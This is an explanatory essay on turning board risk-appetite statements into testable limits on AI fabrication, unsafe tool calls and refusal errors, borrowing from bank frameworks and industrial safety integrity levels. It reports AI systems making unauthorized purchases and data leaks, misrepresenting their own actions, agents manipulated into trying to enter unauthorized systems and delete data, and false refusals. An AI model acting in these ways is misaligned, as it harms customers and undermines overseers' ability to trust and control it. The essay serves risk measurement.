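# Turning risk appetite statements into numeric limits on AI misbehavior

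## What is a risk appetite statement, and what is being limited?

A risk appetite statement is a written account of how much risk, and which kinds, an organization will take to reach its goals. The board of directors approves it. One line might read, "We have a low appetite for misleading customers." Suppose a travel company with this statement is about to release a chatbot that answers questions about fares and refunds. In testing, the chatbot misstated the refund rules in 4 out of 1,000 answers, and the engineers have to decide whether that is low. The statement gives no number for "low". It also doesn't specify whether "misleading" includes rounding errors or only falsehoods that cost someone money, or whether to count answers, customers or complaints. Two careful engineers could therefore disagree about whether to release the chatbot.

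Official model wording for AI has the same problem. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) offers departments sample appetite sentences on a five-step scale from "Averse" to "Eager". An averse department has "Zero appetite for AI systems and technology that are unable to reliably function". Every AI system fails sometimes, and the sentence doesn't specify how often one may fail and still count as reliable. On fairness, a "Minimal" department accepts projects with a "low chance" of any repercussion for people's rights, while a "Cautious" one accepts "little chance" of a significant impact. No test can distinguish a low chance from a little chance. The government does ask departments to adapt these examples and make their appetite measurable, but its own likelihood scale starts with a "Rare" band that covers anything under 5%, without specifying a unit or period. If a team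 applied that band to a chatbot that gives a million answers a year, "Rare" could mean anything from one bad answer to 49,000.

### From capacity to limit

Turning the board's sentence into a testable value takes several steps, each with its own term. Risk capacity is the most risk an organization could take without exhausting its resources or breaching its obligations. For the travel company, this might be the compensation it could pay before running out of cash, or the point at which it would break consumer law. Risk appetite is the total amount and kinds of risk the company is willing to take, and it should be well below capacity. Risk tolerance is the boundary for one specific risk within that appetite, such as customers losing money through wrong refund advice. A limit is a measurable value that the system must not exceed, with a stated response if it does. For example, at most 1 refund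 answer in 2,000 may contain a costly invention, and above that rate refund questions go back to human staff. A trigger is a lower value, perhaps 1 in 4,000, that starts an investigation before the limit is reached.

All of this concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, so the test has to run with the safeguards on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, shows how much difference safeguards can make. On deliberately tricky workplace tasks, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, 18.8% of the time. With instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval, the rate was 8.0%.

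Standard-setters don't agree on terms. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), written for banks and their supervisors, defines capacity, appetite and limits but omits "tolerance" because authors give the terms slightly different meanings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary, reissued word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), defines tolerance as a readiness to bear residual risk, which is closer to an attitude than a boundary. It has no entry for capacity or limit. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI risk framework, uses nearly the same definition for AI and does not prescribe any particular tolerance. NIST's glossary also lists other definitions, including the level of risk or degree of uncertainty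 that an organization finds acceptable. A developer and a deployer (the organization that puts the system to use) could therefore both promise to stay "within tolerance" and mean different things, which they can easily avoid by defining the term in their contract.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, published a worked example in 2024 that also features a travel company's chatbot. In its appetite statement, the company accepts "a moderate level of risk" from new technology. Its tolerance statement sets an error rate below 1% on bookings and inquiries, which is an improvement because the chatbot can be tested against it. But later in the same article, the company has a low tolerance for misinformation and aims for incorrect responses in less than 0.5% of interactions. ISACA does not derive either figure, and both count a wrong check-in time the same as a ticket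 for the wrong day.

### Three kinds of misbehavior

Fabrication is an AI output that presents invented or unsupported content as fact. Many writers call it hallucination. The travel chatbot fabricates when it tells a customer they have a 48-hour cancellation right that the company has never offered.

A tool call is an action that an AI system takes through other software, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. It is unsafe if nobody authorized it, or if it causes or risks harm that the organization has ruled out. For example, an assistant makes an unsafe tool call if a customer asks it to compare two flights and it buys one of them. OpenAI's categories of such events include unauthorized transactions, destructive actions, data leaks and messages sent to outsiders without permission. A reader may catch a fabricated answer before acting on it, but a payment has usually gone through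 by the time anyone looks.

A system can make two kinds of refusal error. A missed refusal is answering a request that it should have refused, such as explaining to a caller how to get into somebody else's booking. A false refusal is refusing a request that it should have answered, as when a traveler asks which prescription drugs may go through customs and the chatbot declines to discuss drugs. A change that reduces one error can easily increase the other, so a rate for missed refusals means little without the rate for false refusals.

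One event can belong to two kinds of misbehavior. An assistant that books the wrong flight and then reports that it booked the right one has made both an unsafe tool call and a fabrication, and whoever writes the limits has to decide whether to count the event once or twice.

### The parts of a rate

An engineer can test a failure rate only if its definition includes the events that count as failures (the numerator), the total they are a share of (the denominator), a severity class, a population of uses and a time window. If any of these is missing, two honest people can get different numbers from the same logs.

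The largest misreadings come from mistaking the denominator. The blogger karozieminski explained one example, an 86% "hallucination rate" for OpenAI's model GPT-5.5. The 86% covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it is the share of those for which the model made something up instead of abstaining. Since the model answered 57% of all questions correctly, invented answers came to about 37% of the total, which is still a lot. The problem is less obvious in OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, where the overall rate of misaligned outcomes without the approval instructions is 3.4% and the rate for unauthorized transactions alone is 6.8%. A part cannot exceed the whole over the same set of tasks, so the two percentages presumably have different denominators.

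Numerator and severity are harder to separate than they look. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates both per claim and per response. For GPT-4o, 12.9% of claims were incorrect and 20.6% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%, so it did slightly better than GPT-4o per claim but slightly worse per response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains that per-claim rates are generally much lower than per-response rates because most responses contain many claims. GPT-4o made roughly eight claims per response, so if its errors had been randomly distributed and all had counted, about two thirds of its responses would have contained at least one. The published 20.6% is far lower, partly because it excludes minor errors and probably also because errors cluster in bad responses.

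A severity class needs boundaries that suit the use. The UK government has a five-level scale on which a cost to citizens of less than £1,000 is negligible and one above £100,000 is catastrophic. That scale may suit a department's accounts, but a travel company whose typical customer stands to lose £300 would have to rate every fabrication by its AI as negligible.

A model's measured rate of misbehavior can vary more than tenfold depending on which uses are counted. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive, meaning that its response misrepresented its reasoning or its actions, in 1.6% of real traffic, 5.4% of adversarially chosen prompts, and 25.6% of a set of coding tests. Developers build hard test sets on purpose, since easy ones stop showing differences between models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that error rates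 on such sets do not reflect production. A deployer who copies a developer's figure into a limit is therefore usually setting the limit for the developer's mix of uses. Rates also depend on how the test is run. Fortune (2026) reported that several different scores for GPT-6 Astra could all count as accurate, depending on test conditions, and quoted two Stanford researchers who found that the system card did not always explain those conditions properly.

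ISO distinguishes probability, a number from 0 to 1, from frequency, the number of events per unit of time. A limit needs a time window even when it is expressed as a percentage. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of answers every day of the year except one, when a faulty update raises the rate to 5%. With even traffic, the annual rate is 0.11%, which barely reflects the bad day. A daily window would have caught it, but would also produce more false alarms because the samples are smaller.

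### One system, four numbers

A hypothetical chatbot has 100,000 customers, who each have 20 conversations a year with 10 answers per conversation, and 1 answer in 1,000 contains a serious fabrication. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate per answer.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
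| Answers with a serious fabrication | given | 0.1% |
| Conversations with at least one | 1 − 0.999¹⁰ | 1.0% |
| Customers who meet at least one in a year | 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ | 18% |
| Serious fabrications in a year | 20,000,000 × 0.001 | 20,000 |

The company could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of answers are free of serious fabrications, even though nearly one customer in five encounters one each year. That share assumes that failures are independent. If failures cluster because some customers keep asking about the one topic that the chatbot gets wrong, fewer customers encounter a failure, but those affected encounter several. The share of affected customers could then be anywhere between 0.1% and 18%, with the yearly total still at 20,000 failures. A limit per answer would not distinguish between these cases, although customers would notice the difference.

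The choice of unit has the same effect in real data. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The sevenfold gap comes purely from counting people instead of messages. Both figures measure distress among users, which may occur even if the model did nothing wrong. OpenAI added that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

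### Behavior, harm and capability

A limit can cap how often a system does something wrong (a limit on behavior) or the consequences (a limit on harm), such as customers losing more than £50,000 a year through wrong refund advice. Harm can change quickly even when the system's behavior doesn't. If traffic doubles, the harm roughly doubles while the error rate per answer stays the same. If staff start checking every refund before it goes out, the harm falls although the chatbot is no better. Boards mostly care about harm, but engineers can mostly adjust behavior, so somebody has to convert one limit into the other, using the volume of use and the share of failures that end in a loss.

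A capability limit concerns what a model could do if someone used it for that purpose, however rarely that happens. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. For biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and "Critical" if it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Neither definition includes a failure rate. A model that crosses a threshold requires stronger safeguards.

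GPT-6 Astra shows why an organization can't substitute one of these limits for another. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with heavier protections. In the workplace tests without the approval instructions, its rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4%, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A deployer who tracked only behavior would have seen this improvement but missed the increase in capability, and a rare failure by a more capable model could well do more damage than a common failure by a weaker one.

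### Why a limit needs both words and a number

A statement made only of words is not enough because nobody can show that it was breached. Whatever the travel chatbot does, someone can argue afterwards that the company's appetite for misleading customers was still low. The Financial Stability Board therefore wants a bank's statement to include quantitative measures, along with qualitative sentences that explain why the bank takes or avoids a risk.

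The explanation matters because a number on its own can measure the wrong thing. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on questions about images after removing the images, and counted it as deception when the model answered anyway. The rate was 88.8%, against 34.3% for the previous model. Part of the rise came from prompts with strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left no room for saying that the image was missing. With looser instructions the rate was 54%, which is still bad, but a team acting on the first number alone would have misjudged the size of the problem and part of its cause. NIST also warns that people can oversimplify or game a metric. The travel company's chatbot could meet any limit on fabrication, including zero, by refusing every question, and only someone who knew why the board wanted a chatbot could tell that this was a failure.

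## How do banks turn risk appetite into limits?

In November 2013, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published principles for turning banks' risk appetite into limits. Two years earlier, it had found that banks had not widely adopted risk appetite frameworks that they and their supervisors could act on and measure. The principles are mainly for institutions whose failure could destabilize the whole financial system, but smaller banks and insurers can apply them in proportion.

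### From the boardroom to the business line

The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft the appetite statement together, and the board of directors approves it. In some banks, senior managers approve it and the board only "notes" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better, and suggests that supervisors read board minutes to check that the directors didn't approve it without scrutiny.

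The three executives then translate the statement into limits for each business line, such as mortgages or trading. Each limit is a share of the bank's total appetite. The head of a business line is accountable for staying within its limit, and the chief risk officer monitors this independently so that the people who profit from a risk are not the only ones measuring it. Internal auditors check the whole process, including whether staff report breaches.

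When a business line breaches a limit, its head has to tell the chief risk officer and senior management promptly. If the breach is material and could push the whole bank past its risk appetite, the chief risk officer reports it to the chief executive and the board. The chief executive also needs a policy for telling the supervisor about serious breaches. The FSB expects managers to act on exposures that are close to a limit as well as those beyond it, which in effect requires a trigger below the limit, though the FSB doesn't use that word. It also wants pay schemes to give managers a reason to stay within the appetite.

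One of the FSB's examples of risk appetite is testable. A bank's treasurer can calculate whether the bank would still meet its expected payments if it lost access to all unsecured funding (money borrowed without collateral) for up to 12 months.

### A loss budget, divided up

Suppose a bank's risk capacity, the most it can lose in a year without breaching its capital requirements, is £750 million. The board sets its risk appetite at £500 million. The executives divide this into limits and set a trigger at 80% of each one.

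| Level | Annual loss limit | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bank | £500m | £400m |
| Household lending | £200m | £160m |
| Business lending | £150m | £120m |
| Trading | £60m | £48m |
| Operations (fraud, errors, system failures) | £40m | £32m |
| Unallocated reserve | £50m | none |

The head of each line divides the share again, for example between trading desks. With only an annual limit, the bank would often react too late. If business lending has lost £75 million by the end of March, it is still well below its trigger, but at that pace it will lose £300 million by December, twice its limit. The bank also needs quarterly limits, or a trigger based on the pace of losses.

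Suppose business lending reaches its £120 million trigger in August. The chief risk officer investigates and finds that most of the losses come from one industry. The bank could stop lending to that industry. Or, if household lending is having a good year, the bank could cut the household limit to £170 million and raise the business limit to £180 million, leaving the total unchanged. The Financial Stability Board allows such transfers if senior management, and where appropriate the board, approves them.

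The table adds up the limits as if every business line could have its worst year at once, which is cautious. If bad years in different lines were independent, and each limit were the same multiple of the standard deviation of that line's losses (how much they vary from year to year), the total would be lower. Leaving average losses aside, the same multiple for the four lines combined would be √(200² + 150² + 60² + 40²), or about £260 million instead of £450 million, because a bad year in one line would usually be an ordinary year in the others. A bank that relied on this calculation could raise all four limits by 73% and still expect to stay within £450 million. But in a recession, households and companies default at the same time, and the four raised limits add up to about £780 million, more than the bank's entire capacity.

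The FSB asks banks to consider how risks in different business lines interact and to run stress tests across the whole institution. A company that uses one AI model in ten departments has even more reason to do this, since a faulty update would affect all ten on the same day.

### What makes a good limit

The Financial Stability Board wants limits to be measurable, specific to the bank's actual portfolio, forward-looking, and tied to a frequency. They should cover concentrations, such as too many loans in one region, and should not be "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". A bank has to monitor its limits regularly, which costs money, so it shouldn't have more than it can monitor.

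Banks may look at what their peers do, but the FSB warns them against basing limits strictly on peer comparisons or defaulting to regulatory limits. A peer may have twice the capital and different customers, and may have copied its limit from another bank. The FSB defines risk capacity partly by regulatory requirements, so a bank that adopts the regulatory minimum as its limit sets its appetite equal to its capacity and leaves no room for error.

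These tests work well for loans but less well for reputation, the treatment of customers, money laundering and unethical practices, which the FSB also wants in the appetite statement. It accepts non-quantitative boundaries or indicators for these risks, but says that the limits should still be measurable, "even through qualitative assessments". This is in some tension with the advice against subjective limits. If a committee rates the bank's conduct as "amber" each quarter, the limit's reliability depends on the committee's judgment. A bank could reduce the problem by having two reviewers read 200 randomly chosen complaint files each quarter, score them against a written guide, and report a breach if more than five show serious mistreatment. The scores would still involve judgment, but other people could check them.

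### Why some harms don't add up

The transfer from household to business lending worked because a pound lost on a mortgage is the same as a pound lost on a business loan. The bank's accounts record credit losses (from borrowers who don't repay) and market losses (from falling prices) in money. Conduct harms, which come from treating customers badly, have no common unit. If the mortgage team wrongly turned away fewer applicants than expected, it would make no sense to give its unused allowance to the pensions team and let that team mislead more savers. Reputational damage is also hard to measure, because a single case in the newspapers can do more damage than a thousand that nobody hears about.

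Putting a price on conduct harms only partly helps. *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB by Better Markets, a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, gives an example. In July 2025 a student-loan lender settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million. The lender's AI model had used default rates at applicants' colleges as an input, which penalized graduates of historically Black colleges even when they had strong credit. The lender's accounts record the case as a $2.5 million loss, but that figure doesn't measure what the applicants lost, and it would have been zero if nobody had investigated.

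Most AI misbehavior resembles conduct harm. A fabricated answer about mortgage terms may do one customer no harm and lead another to lose a house, and the bank may never find out which happened. A false refusal leaves almost no trace in the accounts. Some unsafe tool calls cause losses that are easier to measure. If an AI agent sends £5,000 to the wrong account, the bank can count that amount against the £40 million operations limit, whoever ends up paying it, but the harm from leaking a customer's records has no obvious monetary value.

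AI systems are easier to observe than staff, though. A bank can put the same 10,000 questions to a chatbot before release and log every answer it gives after release, which it could hardly do with branch employees. It can therefore count bad events fairly well even when it can't estimate their cost. That is a reason to set limits on rates and counts, separated by severity, and to add a money limit only for events whose cost the bank can estimate.

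### What the FSB advises for AI

In June 2026 the same ideas reappeared in a consultation draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which offers financial institutions 12 voluntary practices. Boards and senior managers should consider AI when they set the institution's appetite and tolerance, taking into account how autonomous a system is and how it could affect customers. (The draft uses "tolerance", a term that the FSB avoided in 2013, for the boundaries of specific risks.)

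Boards can also prohibit some uses, such as the FSB's example of fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. A prohibition is easy to apply because a single case breaches it, so nobody has to estimate a rate. But it needs a careful definition, because a bank could claim that a human made every decision even if an employee approved 400 AI loan decisions a day with one click each. The FSB seems aware of this problem, since it suggests investigating when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them.

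For permitted uses, the FSB wants thresholds that separate acceptable performance, results that need investigation, and results that indicate significant issues. These thresholds can serve as a trigger and a limit, provided the bank has decided how it will respond, for example by retiring the system, restricting it to lower-risk work, or adding human checks.

The FSB considers it "generally preferable" to set thresholds before seeing any outputs. Suppose a chatbot answers 96% of test questions correctly. A team that has already promised its managers a launch date can easily argue that 95% was always good enough. If it had written down 98% beforehand, it would at least have to explain why it lowered the threshold. The FSB concedes that thresholds may be harder to set in advance for agents, because testers have to judge whether the agent took appropriate steps as well as whether it reached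 its goal. Generative AI outputs are also hard to score because a question can have several acceptable answers.

The FSB's advice is more concrete for agents that handle money. It suggests human approval or dual authorization for transactions above a value set by the institution, along with restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems. A cap on unapproved payments fits well into a loss budget because the bank doesn't need a reliable estimate of the agent's error rate to use it. If an agent can make at most 500 payments a day without approval, each of no more than £1,000, its unapproved payments can't total more than £500,000 a day, provided that it can't get around the cap.

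The FSB published the final version on October 15, 2026. It still has 12 voluntary practices, the first of which still links AI adoption to risk appetite, according to a news summary, DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The revisions added considerations on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one case study in the final report, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

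In April 2026, US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty models. The new guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving". As Better Markets pointed out, existing frameworks therefore provide the least coverage for the most consequential kinds of AI. A US bank can borrow methods from the guidance to set a limit on its chatbot's fabrications, but the guidance doesn't require it to.

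Regulators in Singapore and the UK have worked with the industry on practical guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore convened Project MindForge, a group of financial institutions and technology companies. The group produced a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026. In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority set up an AI Consortium in May 2025 to gather views on how firms use AI. The FSB presents both as examples of shared learning, not as sources of binding limits.

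### When limits become paperwork

In his 2009 essay *The Risk Management of Nothing*, British accounting professor Michael Power argued that an impoverished idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. Banks treated appetite as a quantity the board could fix in advance, whereas Power saw it as the result of a continuing process within the organization that involves values as much as metrics. He also thought the need to leave an audit trail had shaped risk management too much. A bank could have complete records of its controls and still miss the dangers that came from its connections with other banks.

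JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses in 2012 fit part of this criticism. US Senate investigators found that the trading unit responsible breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in the first four months of that year. When one closely watched measure went over its limit in January, the bank adopted a new model that cut the unit's result on that measure by about half. Staff recorded the breaches, but the trading continued, and the trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. An AI team could make the same mistake by switching to a more lenient grader when its chatbot exceeds a limit on fabrication.

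Defenders of limits can reply that this was a failure to act on them. The Financial Stability Board took a similar view in 2013, when it wrote that the most effective frameworks are built into an institution's decisions. It suggested that supervisors ask a bank how its risk appetite had affected what it did. This is a good test for AI deployers too. If nobody can name a release that a limit delayed or a feature that it restricted, the limit probably doesn't affect decisions. But the FSB gave no data showing that banks with better frameworks lose less money.

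The FSB describes one bank that postponed a machine-learning model it had developed for its trading business. The bank expected the model to beat its existing one, which didn't use AI. In testing, the new model did not consistently do better, and its training data did not represent the data it would meet in use, so the bank kept the old model. Better Markets noted that this was the only one of the FSB's case studies in which responsible adoption led to restraint, and asked for more examples of things going wrong. A single case doesn't show how often test results stop a release.

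### The dispute over specificity

The FSB's practices are voluntary, but the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). This helps explain why respondents to the consultation argued over how specific the practices should be.

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, generally supported the practices in its response to the FSB, but warned that readers could take some parts as "more prescriptive than intended" (GFMA, 2026). It asked the FSB to present items such as dedicated AI inventory tools and named cybersecurity frameworks as examples only. It thought boards should focus on matters such as strategy and risk appetite and let others approve individual models. It also wanted lighter documentation and testing for low-risk uses, such as internal productivity tools.

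Better Markets found the language clear but wrote that "enforceability and specificity are where the gap lies". If banks have a commercial reason to move fast and can choose which practices to adopt, they may pick what they already do. The group asked for a named senior person to answer for every high-risk use, even when a vendor built the AI. It also said banks should reassess a system whenever it does something outside its documented scope, and should have to justify giving an agent full autonomy over customers' money.

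GFMA is right that a single number would not suit every bank. It would also encourage banks to default to the regulatory limit, as the FSB warned in 2013. GFMA adds that banks often depend on AI suppliers for information and may lack the bargaining power to get it. A bank can still test a supplier's model on its own questions, but it may not learn in time that the supplier has changed the model.

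Better Markets' objection is harder to answer, because a bank that chooses both the practice and the threshold can always comply. But the group didn't propose any failure rates either. It asked for requirements on who is accountable for a system and when the bank must review it. Supervisors could be similarly specific about thresholds without setting the numbers themselves. They could require each bank to write down its own thresholds before testing and show them the results.

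## How do safety integrity levels set a tolerable failure rate?

Unlike banks, which divide the total loss they can bear among business lines, engineers who protect chemical plants and railways start with one kind of accident. They decide how often it may happen, then work out how reliable the protection against it must be. Their main reference is IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry.

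Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the protection they are designing, then set a tolerable frequency. The safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, must reduce the estimated frequency to the tolerable one. The size of that reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability.

| Level | Chance of failing on demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
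|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first column suits a shutdown system that may sit idle for ten years and then has to work. The second suits a system that runs continuously, such as a train's speed control. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) explains that the columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. With one demand a year, a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 years.

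### A worked example

Suppose a chemical reactor overheats about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. It has a relief valve, which fails to open one time in 50. With the valve alone, the reactor would explode 0.1 × 1/50 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The company decides it can tolerate 0.00001 explosions a year, or one in 100,000 years. It therefore adds an automatic shutdown that must fail no more than 0.00001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.005 of the times it is needed, or 1 in 200, which is in the SIL 2 band.

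Engineers call this layer of protection analysis. Each independent layer lowers the reliability required of the others. Without the relief valve, the shutdown would have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, the strict end of SIL 3.

The SIL 2 band is less precise than the calculated limit of 0.005. A shutdown that fails on 0.009 of demands also counts as SIL 2, but it would allow 0.000018 explosions a year, 80% more than the company can tolerate. The company should therefore write 0.005 into the specification as well as "SIL 2".

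The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose a sticky deposit blocks both the relief valve and the shutdown's sensor in one of every 1,000 overheating events. That alone causes 0.0001 explosions a year, ten times the tolerable rate, however reliable the two layers are otherwise.

Even experts can mix up the units. In one of Redmill's examples, equipment fails dangerously with a probability of 10⁻² per hour, and the tolerable figure is 10⁻⁹ per hour. He concludes that the protection system must achieve a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which he rates as SIL 2. But multiplying two hourly rates doesn't give an hourly rate, so the protection system's figure has to be a probability of failure per demand. At 10⁻⁷ per demand, the requirement is a hundred times stricter than the strictest end of SIL 4.

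### Where "tolerable" comes from

The arithmetic depends on the tolerable frequency, which engineers can't calculate from the equipment. In Britain, many take it from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. An annual risk of death is generally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million, it is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Risks in between are tolerable only if the company has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

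These figures apply to a person's total risk from an activity, so the plant, like the bank in the previous section, has a total to divide among its hazards. If the reactor explosion would certainly kill somebody who lives next door, a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year uses a tenth of that person's limit, and ten such hazards on the same site would use all of it.

HSE has separate criteria for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this figure from a political decision, in which ministers judged the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, to be just tolerable after improvements. For new housing near a chemical plant, HSE usually advises against permission if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, which is ten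 times stricter than its general limit for the public. It can be stricter because refusing permission costs much less than altering a plant that already has neighbors. An AI deployer could set a stricter limit for a feature it hasn't launched than for one that customers already depend on.

HSE calls its figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license adventure activity centers, although the historic risk of death was low. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticizes how industry uses such targets.

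The ALARP duty matters more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's since-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* reduced this to two questions for operators of major hazard sites: what more could they do, and why haven't they done it?

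To put numbers on the duty, that guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A new sensor that prevented 0.001 deaths a year for 20 years would prevent 0.02 deaths in total, a benefit worth £33,000. The guidance mentions a suggestion that, near the upper limit of tolerable risk, a cost becomes grossly disproportionate only at ten times the benefit, so the company might have to spend up to £330,000 on the sensor.

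French railways instead use a comparison known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"). A new system must be no more dangerous overall than the equivalent system it replaces. This avoids deciding how many deaths are tolerable, but it requires a reliable record of the old system's accidents. A travel company replacing its call center with a chatbot under this rule would first have to find out how often its human staff give wrong refund advice. The rule can also make an old, poor standard permanent, which ALARP is less likely to do.

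HSE's figures concern deaths, so a company can't use them to limit fabrication. But it can borrow their structure, with an upper rate that it never accepts, a lower rate at which it stops looking for improvements, and a duty to keep improving in between. That duty matters for AI because the technology changes quickly. If a new model would halve the rate of fabrication at no extra cost, a company with an ALARP duty would need a good reason not to switch, whereas a fixed limit alone would let it keep any old model that met the limit.

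Redmill points out a conflict between ALARP and SILs. Engineers choose a SIL when they write the specification, but they can't know what is reasonably practicable until they have compared designs and costs. Choosing a SIL at that stage therefore fixes the tolerable risk too early. A team could avoid this by treating its first target failure rate as a maximum and checking during design whether a lower one is affordable.

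### Worn parts and faulty designs

When a relief valve fails because its spring has corroded, the failure is random. Nobody can predict which valve will fail next, but records from thousands of similar valves give a usable failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification or design. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic. If a programmer forgot about leap years, for example, the program will fail every February 29, on every machine that runs it, until somebody corrects the code.

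The failure rate of a program with a systematic fault depends on how often the triggering input arrives, so the rate can rise even though nobody has changed the program. Duplicating the program doesn't lower the rate, because both copies fail on the same inputs, whereas two valves that each fail one time in 100, for independent reasons, fail together only one time in 10,000. For the same reason, a company can't expect much from having a model check its own answers if the error comes from something false that both copies learned.

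Testing can't demonstrate the lowest failure rates in any practical time, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements at each level for how engineers develop the system. According to Redmill, SIL 1 requires a quality system, repeatable and documented development, thorough checks, records of all decisions, and an independent assessment. Higher levels require more rigor.

The SCSC Newsletter's *Software SILs*, an article for safety engineers, says there is "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to a level's target failure rate. At best, the link holds on average. Using the techniques is still worthwhile, since careful teams probably make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't prove that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

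### How people misuse the levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a safety function in a particular application, but much of Redmill's paper is about people who treat it as a mark of quality. A supplier advertises a "SIL 3 pump", for example, although the same pump might be critical to safety in one plant and irrelevant to it in another. An AI vendor would make the same mistake by selling a "SIL 2 model" without knowing whether the customer will use it to summarize emails or control a furnace.

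A claim to a safety integrity level needs evidence that the process was followed and that the failure rate is low enough. Some people argue that their system must have reached a level because they followed its procedures. Others claim a level from an optimistic estimate of the failure rate, without having followed the procedures at all.

Redmill also heard someone say, about IEC 61508, that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". IEC 61508 had no provision for combining components into a higher level. The UK's military standard at the time, Defence Standard 00-56, did allow this, but under strict rules on the components' independence. Guidelines for car software derived their levels from how difficult the car would be to control after a failure. Because standards differ in these ways, a SIL means little unless the speaker names the standard.

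IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures, so a team can't set a level until it has analyzed which failures are dangerous. If it counts every failure, it will spend more than it needs to. The safety function itself can also cause harm. In a nightclub, a false fire alarm can start a stampede, and a level set for detecting fires doesn't limit false alarms. Similarly, a false refusal can harm a user who needed an answer.

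A high safety integrity level may also measure the wrong quality. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing after a brief loss of power and took about an hour to restart. For that system, recovering quickly might have mattered more than failing rarely. Similarly, a customer service agent that fails twice a year but stops within a minute could do less damage than one that fails once a year and sends wrong payments all weekend.

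Redmill still considered the levels useful, but not indispensable. A team can instead state the required failure rate and the development work it expects. This is usually the better choice for AI, because the team keeps the calculation without implying that anyone has certified the system.

### Could an AI model hold a level?

The main official guidance on AI in safety functions is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, reissued word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, such as extra testing. No known methods sufficiently reduce the risk of Class III technology. One product can contain several classes. The ordinary code libraries beneath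 a neural network may be Class I, but according to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III.

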